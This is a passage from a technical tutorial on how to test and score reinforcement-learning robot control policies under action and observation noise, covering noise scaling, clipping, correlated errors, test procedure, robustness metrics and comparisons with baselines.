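A σ of 0.1 is 5% of the range from lowest to highest action on Hopper and 12.5% on Humanoid. Using the same absolute σ on all five tasks therefore gives Humanoid 2.5 times as much noise, relative to its action range, as the others. Nie and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling every action range to ±1 before adding noise. The simplest convention is to state σ as a fraction of the action limit, so that 0.1 means an absolute σ of 0.1 on Hopper and 0.04 on Humanoid.

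A task's tolerance for noise depends on its termination rules. A Hopper episode ends when the torso tilts by 0.2 rad (about 11 degrees), while Walker2d allows a tilt of 57 degrees. In HalfCheetah, a stumble slows the robot but does not end the episode. The same σ can therefore end most Hopper episodes and leave HalfCheetah running. The simulator applies these rules to the true state, so a noisy reading of 0.25 rad does not end a Hopper episode if the torso is upright.

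### What clipping does to the noise

Clipping the noisy action to the motor's limits, a step that You and colleagues note their simulator required, changes the noise itself. Suppose that the policy commands the upper limit, a = 1, and σ is 0.3. Half of the errors are positive, and clipping removes them entirely. The other half pass through. The mean executed action is

1 − σ/√(2π) = 1 − 0.40σ ≈ 0.88,

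and its standard deviation is

σ · √(1/2 − 1/(2π)) ≈ 0.58σ ≈ 0.18.

| Commanded action | Mean executed action | Standard deviation of the executed action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.675 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.18 |

When a policy's actions are in the middle of the range, the noise is symmetric and has the stated size. When they are at the limit, the random variation is smaller, but the noise also reduces motor torque by 12% on average, and this loss remains after the variation averages out over many steps.

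Trained policies differ in how often their actions are near a limit. In the *POISE* measurements, ordinary TD3 was often near one on Hopper and Walker2d but rarely on Ant. If a new method produces gentler actions than the baseline, the two receive different disturbances at the same σ, and part of any difference in return comes from that. The remedy is to report, next to σ, the mean and typical size of the difference between the executed and commanded actions for each method.

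Clipping also limits how much noise the test can apply. At a = 0 and σ = 1, the standard deviation of the executed action is only 0.72. As σ grows further, the motor jumps at random between its two limits, so noise levels far above the action limit add almost nothing to the curve.

The test code should clip the action before it reaches the environment. MuJoCo limits the motor's output by itself, but four of the five tasks compute the torque penalty from the action they receive. Without the clip, the penalty includes torque that the motors never deliver.

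### Units for observations, before or after normalization

Observations mix metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second, so noise with the same σ in raw units disturbs each entry differently. A fairer choice is to give the noise on entry i a standard deviation of κ · sᵢ, where sᵢ is the standard deviation of that entry over clean episodes and κ is the noise level. At κ = 0.1, the noise on each entry has a standard deviation one tenth as large as the entry's own. The tester should compute the sᵢ once, from the baseline's clean episodes, and use them for all methods. Otherwise a policy that moves less would receive less noise.

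Scaling noise by a signal's average is a poor substitute for scaling it by the signal's spread. The pressures in the experiment of Paris and colleagues have a large constant part and a small varying part, and only the varying part is useful for control. At σ = 0.1, the noise was 10% of the average reading but more than five times as large as the signal's variation (the ratio of variation to noise was 0.18).

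Khraishi and Okhrati include another relative form, which multiplies the observation by a random factor, for example between 0.8 and 1.2. For that range, the standard deviation of the noise is 11.5% of the reading. This form suits a sensor with an uncertain scale, but it leaves a reading of zero unchanged and barely changes readings near zero, where Hopper needs an accurate torso angle.

Many training programs normalize observations by subtracting a running mean from each entry and dividing by a running standard deviation before the network receives it. Suppose the torso angle has a standard deviation of 0.05 rad and a joint velocity has a standard deviation of 4 rad/s. Noise of σ = 0.1 on the raw readings is twice the angle's standard deviation and 0.025 times the velocity's. The same σ added after normalization is 0.1 times the standard deviation of each, or 0.005 rad and 0.4 rad/s.

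Either test is legitimate, but the physical size of noise added after normalization depends on the statistics collected in each training run, so two methods with different statistics would face different physical errors at the same σ. Adding noise of scale κ · sᵢ to the raw readings treats the observation dimensions just as evenly and avoids this problem. The running statistics must also stay frozen during the test, or the normalizer will adapt to the noise and the tested policy will no longer be the trained one.

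### Fresh errors and lasting errors

Most published tests draw a new error at every step. Real errors often last longer, as when a sensor has a slight offset that drifts slowly. A simple model is

ηₜ₊₁ = ρ ηₜ + √(1 − ρ²) · σ · ξₜ,

where ξₜ is a fresh standard Gaussian number and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old error survives each step. The factor in front of σ keeps the overall standard deviation at σ for every ρ. With ρ = 0 the errors are fresh, with ρ = 0.9 an error fades over about ten steps, and with ρ = 1 it becomes a fixed offset for the whole episode.

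A policy can average out errors that are independent at each step, but not errors that persist. Over 100 steps, the mean of independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.1σ, compared with about 0.41σ when successive errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.9. In the one-variable controller with gain 0.5, independent observation noise gives the position a variance of only σ²/3, but a fixed offset shifts the position by the full offset. Paris and colleagues suggest that their policy may have coped with heavy noise partly because successive errors were independent. If so, the result would not carry over to a sensor that drifts.

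Robust-Gymnasium can apply a disturbance at every step, once per episode or at chosen intervals. Zhang and colleagues also tested sticky actions, where the agent's previous action repeats with a probability of 0.25. Sticky actions also produce a lasting error, and its size depends on how fast the policy's actions change.

The effect of noise drawn fresh at each step also depends on the length of a step. Hopper receives a new error every 0.008 s, or 125 per second, and HalfCheetah every 0.05 s, or 20 per second. Fewer, longer errors cancel less well, so with equal σ and equal motors, the random push that builds up over one second is 2.5 times as large at HalfCheetah's rate as at Hopper's.

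### Levels from real sensors and motors

A data sheet can supply noise levels that match actual hardware. For example, a joint sensor that divides a full turn into 4,096 steps has steps 0.0015 rad wide. Rounding to the nearest step gives a roughly uniform error with a standard deviation of the step width divided by √12, or 0.00044 rad. If the robot computes velocity from two successive readings 0.008 s apart, both readings contribute errors, and dividing by 0.008 magnifies them. The velocity error has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.00044 / 0.008 ≈ 0.08 rad/s, almost 180 times the number for the angle.

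For gyroscopes, manufacturers usually give a noise density, which is multiplied by the square root of the bandwidth to get the standard deviation σ. A density of 0.01 degrees per second per √Hz and a bandwidth of 62.5 Hz give 0.08 degrees per second, or 0.0014 rad/s. If an accuracy stated as "±x" is a hard bound, σ is at most x, and about x/√3 for a uniform error. If it covers 95% of readings, σ is about x/2. The stated accuracy may also include a constant offset, which the test should include as a lasting error.

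To convert a motor's torque error to action noise, the tester divides it by the torque at an action of 1. If the torque is accurate to within ±5% of the maximum and the error is uniformly distributed over that range, its standard deviation is σ = 0.029 on a ±1 action scale. Hopper's model file multiplies the action by 200 to get torque in newton metres, so the popular σ = 0.1 is a standard deviation of 20 newton metres. Real motors also have lag and friction, which independent noise does not reproduce.

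For example, in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained a walking policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in simulation with observation noise based on measurements from the real robot. They give the noise as bounds. The last column shows these bounds converted, assuming uniformly distributed errors.

| ANYmal reading | Bound | Standard deviation |
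|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | ±0.01 rad | 0.006 rad |
| Joint velocity | ±1.5 rad/s | 0.87 rad/s |
| Body's rotation speed | ±0.2 rad/s | 0.12 rad/s |
| Body's linear velocity | ±0.1 m/s | 0.06 m/s |

Compared with these figures, σ = 0.1 on every raw observation is about 17 times too large for the joint angles and about 9 times too small for the joint velocities. This noise is unrealistic for a robot of this kind, though it may still be useful as a stress test. Predicting behaviour on hardware requires a separate σ for each type of sensor.

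### Matching the two channels

Action noise and observation noise with the same σ can differ in difficulty, because the policy's sensitivity scales observation noise before it reaches the motors and because the two have different units. An observation error of 0.1 can become an action error of 0.5 under a sensitive policy, or 0.02 under a smooth one.

Paris and colleagues measured this conversion by comparing the action computed from noisy readings with the action computed from exact ones. At σ = 0.1, the action error was about 11 times the action's normal variation, while the reading error was between 5 and 6 times the readings' normal variation. At σ = 0.5, both ratios were about 25. The conversion factor changes with the noise level, so a tester has to measure it at each level.

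The same comparison gives a way to match the channels:

1. Run the baseline without noise and store the states it visits.
2. For each stored state s, draw several errors η at the chosen observation level and compute π(s + η) − π(s).
3. Take the root mean square of these differences over all states, draws and motors, as a fraction of the action limit.
4. Use the result as σ in the action-noise test.

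When the noise levels are matched on the baseline, the action-noise and observation-noise tests disturb its actions by the same typical amount, so any remaining difference in lost return comes from the kind of error. The levels need to stay the same for the other methods. A smoother policy turns the same observation noise into smaller action errors, which is the advantage an observation-noise test is meant to reveal. Rematching the levels for each method would remove that advantage from the results.

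Action noise and observation noise still have different effects after matching. TD3's policy network ends in a tanh function, which keeps the output within the limits and flattens near them. At an output of 0.95, tanh passes on less than a tenth of a small change in its input. Observation noise therefore hardly moves a command at the limit, while action noise moves it inward half of the time. Observation noise also disturbs several motors together, in a pattern set by the policy's weights.

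Another way to match action and observation noise is to choose, for each channel, the level at which the baseline keeps, say, 80% of its clean return. This takes more test episodes but does not depend on how the two kinds of error act on the robot.

### The grid of levels

A single noise level is a weak test, because return can stay flat over a wide range of noise and then collapse. You et al. used five levels, the highest five times the lowest. Xu et al. varied action noise from 0.1 to 0.4, and Paris et al. tested noise from 0 to 1.

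A practical grid starts at zero and roughly doubles at each step, such as 0, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 of the action limit. Doubling also checks the theory, since the loss should quadruple from one level to the next as long as the errors are small. The lowest nonzero level can come from a data sheet. The highest should be one at which the baseline has lost most of its return, so that the curve shows the collapse in performance. A short trial with a few baseline policies is enough to find this level. The tester should fix the grid before scoring the new method, since otherwise it is easy to pick, even unintentionally, the levels at which that method looks best.

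A complete statement for observation noise names the disturbed entries, their units or spreads, and whether the noise enters before or after normalization. For action noise on Humanoid, it could read:

"At every control step, the test code added independent Gaussian noise to each of the frozen policy's 17 actions. The noise had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 times the action limit (0.04 in the task's units). The code clipped each noisy action to ±0.4 and left the observations unchanged. It repeated the test with standard deviations of 0, 0.025, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4 times the limit."

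## Running the test and scoring one policy

A noise test needs little code and little computing time. A program runs each trained policy for several episodes at every noise level and stores each episode's result. All scores come from these stored results, so a tester can add another score later without running the robots again.

### The procedure

An action-noise test has the following outline, with σ as a fraction of the action limit:

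```
for each method:
  for each training seed:
    policy = load the final checkpoint
    freeze the weights and the observation statistics
    for each noise level sigma, starting with 0:
      for episode = 1 to E:
        obs   = environment.reset(seed = 10000 + episode)
        noise = new random generator(seed = 20000 + episode)
        until the episode ends:
          a = policy.deterministic_action(obs)
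          z = one standard normal number per motor, from noise
          obs, reward, terminated, truncated =
              environment.step(clip(a + sigma * limit * z))
        log method, training seed, sigma, episode,
            return, number of steps, terminated
```

For observation noise, the program draws one z per observation entry, computes the action from obs + sigma · s · z, and executes that action unchanged. Here, s lists each entry's standard deviation over clean episodes.

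A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network weights. The tester can decide before seeing any results to test the final checkpoint. Picking the checkpoint with the highest clean return instead would favour policies that had a lucky evaluation.

For SAC, the deterministic action is the mean of the policy's Gaussian distribution. Sampling actions instead would add the policy's own randomness to the test. With a sampling standard deviation of 0.3, test noise of 0.1 would raise the total standard deviation only from 0.30 to 0.32, and the curve of score against noise would look falsely flat. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the mean action for this reason and because it matches how a deployed robot would act.

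Some methods need more than the policy network to choose an action. *Drift, Then Spread* (2026) evaluates its policy by generating ten candidate actions and executing the one its critic rates highest. The tester has to freeze the critic as well as the policy, and in an observation-noise test both should receive the same noisy reading.

Gymnasium's step function returns two signals for the end of an episode. "Terminated" means that the robot broke a rule of the task, which on the walking tasks means a fall, and "truncated" means that it reached the step limit. Falls can't be counted from a log that merges the two.

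Published tests use few episodes. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) ran 10 per policy in *RORL*, a paper on training robust policies from a fixed dataset, and You, Wang and Liu (2025) ran 30 in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*. That may be enough when every episode goes well, but it is too few near the noise level where the policy's score collapses. If half of the episodes earn 3,500 points and the other half end in a fall at 700, the standard deviation is 1,400, so the standard error of the mean is about 440 with 10 episodes and 140 with 100. More episodes make the score of one policy more precise, but comparing methods still requires more training seeds.

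The whole test takes less computation than training. Each of the ten policies, one per training seed, runs for 30 episodes at each of 11 settings (one clean, plus five noise levels on each of the two channels). That makes 3,300 episodes, or at most 3.3 million simulator steps. Training the ten policies took ten million steps, plus network updates.

### Checks before any scoring

At noise level 0, the test should reproduce the clean return. The most useful check is to evaluate the same checkpoint with the training library's own evaluation function and the same reset seeds. On one machine with the same software, the returns should match exactly, because neither the policy nor the physics is random after the reset. A mismatch usually means that the program failed to load the observation statistics, kept updating them, or sampled SAC's actions instead of using the deterministic ones.

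However, the level-0 result may not match the number in a paper. *Drift, Then Spread* evaluates every 10,000 training steps and averages the last ten evaluations, so its score for a training run is an average over ten policies from the last tenth of training. A final-checkpoint test scores only the last of these policies.

At the other end of the curve, a very high noise level should bring the return down to that of a random policy. With Gaussian action noise, the tester should compare against a policy that picks one of the two action limits at random for each motor, because clipping turns very large errors into commands at one limit or the other. The usual random policy, which draws actions uniformly between the limits, has a smaller torque penalty on HalfCheetah. The penalty there is 0.1 times the sum of the squared actions, which over a full episode comes to about 200 points for uniform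 actions and 600 for actions at the limits. If the noise instead replaces actions with uniform random ones at some probability, probability 1 gives exactly the uniform random policy.

Observation noise has no such exact target, but at a very high level it makes the observations meaningless, so the policy's return should be about as poor as a random policy's. If the return stays high, the noise is probably not reaching the network, or the policy hardly uses its observations.

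A third check is the standard deviation of the logged difference between executed and commanded actions. It should be close to σ for commands in the middle of the range and about 0.58σ for commands at the limit. If it is exactly σ everywhere, the program probably measured the noise before clipping.

### Reusing the same random numbers

The procedure gives every method the same starting poses and the same noise draws, so that no method gets an easier test by luck. Reuse can also make the comparison more precise. *FlowCred* (2026), a paper on training video generators, includes the standard formula for the variance of an average difference between two methods over M shared seeds:

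(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂) / M.

Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two methods' results, and σ₁₂ is their covariance, which is positive when both tend to do well on the same seeds. With independent seeds, the last term is zero. If each method's return has a standard deviation of 1,000 and the test has 30 episodes, the difference between the means has a standard error of 258 with independent seeds. Shared seeds reduce it to 183 if the returns have a correlation of 0.5, but only to 252 if the correlation is 0.05.

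For walking robots the correlation is probably near the low end, because the effect of a noise draw depends on what the robot is doing at that moment. At step 300, one method's robot may be landing while the other's is in mid-air, so the same push harms only one of them. Even two copies of the same policy diverge, as in the experiments of Young and Pugeault. If the gap between them grows exponentially at 0.066 per step, it goes from 10⁻⁴ to 1 in about 140 steps. Two different policies choose different actions from the first step. Once the robots' motions have diverged, the shared draws act much like independent ones for the rest of a 1,000-step episode.

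*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) reports the same dependence on correlation in a simulated economy with learning agents. Shared seeds helped when the outcomes rose and fell together, and made no difference when the correlation was weak. Reusing seeds takes no extra work, so a tester should do it anyway, but should compute the correlation from the log before relying on a gain in precision. Whatever the correlation, reusing seeds lets anyone rerun a single episode exactly, for example to watch a fall.

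Reuse also requires separate random generators. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns against using one global seed for a whole experiment. Initializing networks of different sizes takes different numbers of random draws, so the shared generator is in a different state for each method when the environment first uses it. A noise test has the same problem if one method samples candidate actions and the other does not. If all episodes share one generator, a robot that falls early uses fewer draws and shifts the noise in every later episode. The procedure therefore creates a new noise generator for each episode.

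### Scores from one noise curve

One invented example illustrates all the scores. The policy below controls Hopper under action noise. On the same task, a random policy earns 20 points and a standard trained policy earns 3,020 without noise.

| Noise level σ | Mean return | Retained fraction | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,500 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 0.025 | 3,480 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| 0.05 | 3,400 | 0.97 | 1.13 |
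| 0.1 | 3,100 | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| 0.2 | 1,500 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 400 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

**Raw return** is the mean over the E episodes at one noise level:

R(σ) = (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_E) / E,

where G is the return of one episode. It requires no reference values, and a paper should always report it, because every other score can be computed from it. But its scale differs from task to task, and very different behaviour can produce the same number. On Hopper, a return of 1,000 could come from a robot that balances on the spot for the full episode, or from one that hops at 3.5 points per step and falls at step 286. Dividing each return by the number of steps separates the two.

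**Retained fraction** is the return under noise divided by the same policy's clean return:

F(σ) = R(σ) / R(0).

The example policy retains 1,500/3,500 = 43% of its noise-free return at σ = 0.2. This fraction measures only the relative loss, so it can favour policies with low noise-free returns. A policy whose return falls from 1,000 to 900 retains 90%, but it performs worse than the example policy at every noise level up to 0.2.

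A policy can retain most of its return under noise and still have a low return. The trajectory-entropy study by You and colleagues tested policies on six walking and running tasks. At action noise of 0.30, their own method retained 90.1% of its return and a competing method, RPC, retained 90.7%. But when they divided each return by that of the best method on the task, theirs scored 0.89 and RPC 0.56. (Their tables call the retained percentages "performance drops", so a reader could easily mistake 99.1% retained for a 99.1% loss.) The extreme case is a policy that never learned the task. One of the baselines of Yang and colleagues, a version of SAC with ten critics, scored 0.8 out of 100 on a Hopper dataset without noise and averaged 0.79 under random observation noise.

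**Normalized score** places the return between two fixed reference policies:

N(σ) = (R(σ) − R_random) / (R_ref − R_random).

Both references come from clean runs and stay the same at all noise levels. The example policy scores (1,500 − 20)/(3,020 − 20) = 0.49 at σ = 0.2. Unlike the retained fraction, this score favors policies with a high clean return, so a policy can lose much of its return to noise and still score above 1.

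A normalized score of 1 means different things in different papers because they use different reference returns. *MINT* (2026) takes its random and expert scores from D4RL, a collection of robot datasets with published reference returns, except for Humanoid, where it uses values from an extension called Minari. *RN-D* (Bian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) normalizes by TD3's return. *Drift, Then Spread* divides by the mean return of its own method and does not subtract a random policy's return. Yang and colleagues also multiply by 100. A paper should print its reference returns so that readers can undo the scaling.

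**Half-return level** is the noise level at which half of the clean return is gone. The tester finds the two neighbouring levels a and b between which the curve crosses R(0)/2 and interpolates:

σ₅₀ = a + (b − a) · (R(a) − R(0)/2) / (R(a) − R(b)).

Half of 3,500 is 1,750, which lies between the returns at 0.1 and 0.2, so linear interpolation gives σ₅₀ = 0.1 + 0.1 · 1,350/1,600 ≈ 0.18. This score is in the units of the noise, so it is easy to compare with a data sheet, but it is only as precise as the grid. If the true curve stays near 3,100 until σ = 0.14 and then drops sharply, the policy loses half its return well before 0.18. The score also does not reflect the rest of the curve, including losses at the low noise levels that a real robot is most likely to meet. If the return never drops to half in the test, the entry should be "above 0.4" rather than an extrapolated number.

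**Area under the noise curve** combines all levels into one number. Yang and colleagues call their version the robust score and define it as the plain average of the normalized returns at N increasing noise levels:

robust score = (1/N) · Σ Rs[i].

They also define a weighted version that counts higher levels more:

weighted robust score = 2 / (N(N + 1)) · Σ i · Rs[i].

For normalized returns of 95, 80 and 40, the robust score is 215/3 = 71.7 and the weighted score is (1·95 + 2·80 + 3·40)/6 = 62.5. A policy with returns of 72, 72 and 71 barely reacts to the noise. It has the same robust score, but its weighted score is 71.5. Reporting both scores therefore gives some indication of how steeply the curve falls.

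The plain average corresponds to an area only when the noise levels are evenly spaced. On a grid that doubles at each step, most levels are low, so the average gives them too much weight. The six normalized scores in the example average 0.85. The area under straight lines between the points, divided by the width of the grid, is 0.62, because the policy performs poorly over the wide stretch from 0.2 to 0.4. On an uneven grid, the tester should use the area. Both numbers also depend on where the grid ends. Extending it to σ = 0.8 would lower the score of every policy that collapses before 0.4.

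### Why the retained fraction fails below zero

Pendulum is a small control task in which a motor swings a pendulum upright and holds it there. Its rewards are all penalties, so the best possible return is close to zero and more negative returns are worse. Ahn and colleagues' SAC policies earned about −149.

Suppose that a policy earns −154 without noise and −300 with noise. It has become clearly worse, but its retained fraction is −300/−154 = 1.95, or 195%. Normalization removes the problem. If a random policy earns −1,200 and the clean policy itself serves as the upper reference, the score is

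(−300 + 1,200) / (−154 + 1,200) = 900/1,046 = 0.86.

The policy has kept 86% of its advantage over random behaviour. The half-return level needs the same correction, so its threshold should be halfway between the clean and random returns, here −677, instead of half the clean return.

The error is obvious in Pendulum but can go unnoticed in tasks whose returns can be positive or negative, such as HalfCheetah, which gives no bonus for staying up. A strong HalfCheetah policy has a large positive clean return, so its fraction looks normal until noise makes the robot stumble. The robot then incurs torque penalties without moving, and the fraction falls below zero. A clean return near zero is worse, because the fraction can take almost any value. Normalized scores should therefore be the default whenever a test includes tasks of this kind.

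### The shape of the curve

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, measured noise curves because they wanted to teach robots from imperfect demonstrations and needed to know how much worse a policy becomes as noise increases. They trained agents on five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks and replaced a share η of the actions with uniformly random ones. On the MuJoCo tasks, they used 20 evenly spaced values of η between 0 and 1.

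An S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, described the results well:

R(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀.

The parameter c is the height of the drop, y₀ the floor, x₀ the noise level at the middle of the drop and k its steepness (negative here, because return falls). The average R² across environments and policies was 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit. The assumption used by D-REX, an earlier method that considers only the order of the noise levels, reached 0.812. In Chen and colleagues' example with noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100%, D-REX would place the return at 1% exactly halfway between the other two, just as it would if the middle level were 50%. The weighted robust score has a similar weakness because its weights depend on a level's rank, not its size.

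For a curve with c = 3,500, k = −15, x₀ = 0.3 and y₀ = 0, the returns are:

| Share of random actions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 3,462 | 3,334 | 2,862 | 1,750 | 638 | 166 |

For the same policy, a test at noise level 0.1 alone would show a 4% loss, and a test at 0.4 alone would show an 82% loss. Above the middle of the drop, most policies perform so poorly that the differences between them shrink again. Policies are easiest to tell apart at noise levels around the drop, and finding those levels requires measuring the curve.

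The sigmoid may not carry over exactly to Gaussian noise. Replacing a small share of actions lowers return in proportion to that share, while small Gaussian errors lower it in proportion to σ², so the top of a Gaussian curve should be flatter. A sigmoid with four parameters can also fit almost any smooth curve that falls once and levels off, so the high R² is weak evidence about the cause of the drop.

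A test report should state whether episodes end when the robot falls, because noise curves measured with and without this rule are not comparable. Chen and colleagues note that when Hopper or Ant episodes end at a fall, the return is almost a linear function of episode length. A noise curve on these tasks then mostly measures how long the robot stays up. In their simulation experiments, Chen and colleagues turned off this standard rule, so episodes continued to the step limit even after a fall.

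Testing at only one noise level can also mislead about how the two kinds of noise compare. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed Gu and colleagues' published results for PPO on HalfCheetah at standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.15. Observation noise caused large losses at both levels. Action noise caused smaller losses, but they grew more between the two levels. A test at 0.10 alone would make action noise look like the lesser concern and would not show how fast its losses grew.

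The ranking of methods can change along the curve, as it did in Ahn and colleagues' Hopper tests. They compared ordinary PPO with CAPS, which penalizes the policy for changing its action between neighbouring states. They added uniform noise to each observation entry, within ±σ times that entry's clean standard deviation.

| Observation noise σ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
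| PPO | 2,658 | 2,681 | 2,299 | 1,852 | 1,522 | 1,343 |
| CAPS | 2,440 | 2,337 | 2,205 | 2,040 | 1,729 | 1,500 |

PPO scores higher than CAPS at noise levels up to 0.2, and CAPS scores higher from 0.3 onward, so testing only at 0.1 would give a different winner than testing only at 0.4. At every level, however, each method's 95% confidence interval extends further to either side than the gap between the two methods. At 0.1, for example, the gap is 344 points and the intervals are ±599 and ±538 points. We therefore can't tell from these data where the curves cross, or whether they do. PPO's small gain at 0.1 could also easily be due to chance.

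### Falls and the worst episodes

A mean return can look acceptable even when some episodes go badly wrong. If a policy earns 3,500 points in 24 of 30 episodes and falls in the other six, earning 700 each time, its mean is 2,940, or 84% of the clean return. A second policy that earns 2,940 in every episode has the same mean and never falls. Two further scores show this difference, which matters for a physical robot because a fall could break its leg.

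The **fall share** is the fraction of the E episodes that end with the "terminated" signal. It is 20% for the first policy and zero for the second. HalfCheetah never terminates, so the tester can instead count the episodes that earn less than half of the policy's clean return, which is close to the criterion Rahn and colleagues used for failed policy updates. On manipulation tasks, the tester can use the share of episodes in which the robot reaches its goal, which Bian and colleagues report instead of the return.

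The **worst tenth** is the mean return of the 10% of episodes with the lowest returns. The first policy's three worst episodes out of 30 average 700, and the second policy's worst tenth is 2,940.

Both measures need many episodes. With ten episodes, the worst tenth is a single episode. If a policy never falls in 30 episodes, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true fall share is still almost 10%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 episodes without a fall. The tester should also compute the worst tenth separately for each trained policy. In a pool of episodes from all training seeds, the worst tenth may come entirely from one failed training run, which is a different problem from a good policy that sometimes falls.

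*Myodyssey* (2026) uses such measures together to test a policy that controls a simulated human body through its muscles so that it follows recorded movements. Under Gaussian action noise with σ = 0.1, the paper reports the share of runs without a fall, the share that stay within 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15 metres of the recording, and the average tracking error in millimetres. On stairs and ramps, 91% of the movements stayed within 0.5 metres, and the tracking error was 66 mm. On movements that involve boxes, only 46% did, yet the error was almost the same, at 67 mm, because on stairs and ramps the paper averages the error only over the time before the body first strays by 0.3 metres. Any average taken only over successful stretches leaves out failures in this way, and reporting the share of successes or falls beside it prevents the misreading.

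### Measuring policy sensitivity directly

All the scores so far depend on whole episodes, in which luck and chaos add a good deal of scatter. Policy sensitivity can be measured without simulating any noisy motion. Ahn and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Record the observations that the policy visits.
2. For each observation o, draw ten noise vectors η, with the same scaling as in their return test.
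3. Compute the action for the exact and for the noisy observation, and take half the mean squared difference.

As a formula, with μ for the deterministic or mean action,

S(σ) = ½ · average of ‖μ(o + η) − μ(o)‖².

For small noise, the two actions differ by about Jη, where J is the policy's Jacobian, so S should grow in proportion to σ². Published results for PPO policies trained on Hopper with a constant smoothing penalty follow this closely. S was 1.29, 5.15 and 20.41 (in units of 10⁻⁴) at σ = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, so each doubling of σ multiplied S by nearly four. At σ = 0.30, S was 45.17, slightly below the 46.4 expected from scaling up the value at σ = 0.05.

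Each estimate uses thousands of observations but takes only a few passes through the network. It varies far less than a return does, because errors can't grow over time. The estimate S is also used to convert observation noise to action noise, since √(2S) is the root-mean-square change in the action.

A policy can have low sensitivity and still perform badly. For example, a policy that always outputs the same action has a sensitivity of zero. On Hopper, Ahn and colleagues found similar sensitivities for two smoothing methods whose clean returns under PPO were 3,002 and 1,878. The score does not distinguish action changes that the robot tolerates from those that make it fall, because it contains J but not the curvature B of the return. Two policies also visit different observations, which can account for part of a difference in S. Computing S for both policies on the same pooled set of observations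 checks for this, although some of those observations will be unfamiliar to one of the policies.

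## Comparing with a baseline across seeds and environments

Papers on new training methods usually compare the method with a baseline at the same noise level and report the ratio of the two returns. That ratio depends on how well each method performs without noise and how much each one loses to noise. The choices made in averaging it over several robots and a few training runs can turn a gain of 95% into no gain.

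### Two sources of a lead under noise

Let R_m(σ) and R_b(σ) be the mean returns of the new method and the baseline at noise level σ. Each return equals the clean return times the retained fraction F(σ), so the noisy gain splits into two factors:

R_m(σ) / R_b(σ) = [R_m(0) / R_b(0)] · [F_m(σ) / F_b(σ)],

or, in words, noisy gain = clean gain × ratio of retained fractions.

Suppose noise lowers the baseline's return from 3,000 to 1,500 and the method's return from 4,000 to 1,800. The clean gain is 4,000 / 3,000 = 1.33. The baseline retains 50% of its return and the method 45%, so the second factor is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90, and the noisy gain is 1.33 × 0.90 = 1.20. The method leads by 20% under noise, although it loses a larger share of its return. It is therefore the better choice for a robot with this much noise, but the result is evidence against a claim that it makes policies more robust.

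The split works only if both returns are positive and the clean and noisy scores come from the same frozen policies. Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments*, compared their method with four baselines on six MuJoCo tasks, with noise in both training and evaluation. One kind of noise multiplied all observations by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, drawn once per episode, and the other added Gaussian errors to positions and velocities. Their method led on three of the six tasks under each kind. Because the clean and noisy tasks had separately trained policies, a ratio of the two scores measures how well an algorithm learns in a noisy environment, not how much return a trained policy loses when noise is added.

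### A full example: trajectory entropy

The study of trajectory entropy reinforcement learning (TERL) by You and colleagues includes enough numbers to compute both factors. TERL adds a bonus to the reward in SAC. A second network predicts each action from the previous action and the states before and after it, and the bonus is larger when the policy's actions are easier to predict. This is meant to encourage regular, repetitive gaits, which should be less sensitive to disturbances.

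The baselines were plain SAC and two other methods that favour simple behaviour. RPC limits how much information the policy uses about the sequence of states, and LZ-SAC rewards action sequences that compress well. All methods trained for one million steps with 20 seeds on each of six tasks, five from the DeepMind Control Suite and one with a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid. The table shows the mean clean scores. The last row gives each method's average after dividing each score by the best score on its task.

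| Task | TERL | RPC | LZ-SAC | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 Walk | 137 | 26 | 5 | 85 |
| Hopper Stand | 920 | 568 | 593 | 683 |
| Walker Walk | 972 | 940 | 939 | 962 |
| Cheetah Run | 842 | 772 | 787 | 811 |
| Humanoid Walk | 479 | 53 | 1 | 317 |
| Quadruped Walk | 918 | 842 | 595 | 738 |
| Average share of best score | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

For the noise tests, You and colleagues added Gaussian noise to either the actions or the observations. The next table shows the percentage of its clean score that each method retained.

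| Noise level σ | TERL | RPC | LZ-SAC | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, 0.05 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| Actions, 0.10 | 98.6 | 97.9 | 94.1 | 97.6 |
| Actions, 0.15 | 97.0 | 96.3 | 87.0 | 95.6 |
| Actions, 0.20 | 95.0 | 94.8 | 79.9 | 93.8 |
| Actions, 0.25 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 74.2 | 92.1 |
| Actions, 0.30 | 90.1 | 90.7 | 68.4 | 89.1 |
| Observations, 0.02 | 97.6 | 97.0 | 95.7 | 95.5 |
| Observations, 0.04 | 92.9 | 91.9 | 83.9 | 90.7 |
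| Observations, 0.06 | 87.6 | 87.0 | 78.1 | 86.1 |
| Observations, 0.08 | 83.5 | 83.4 | 74.4 | 81.6 |
| Observations, 0.10 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 73.1 | 77.7 |

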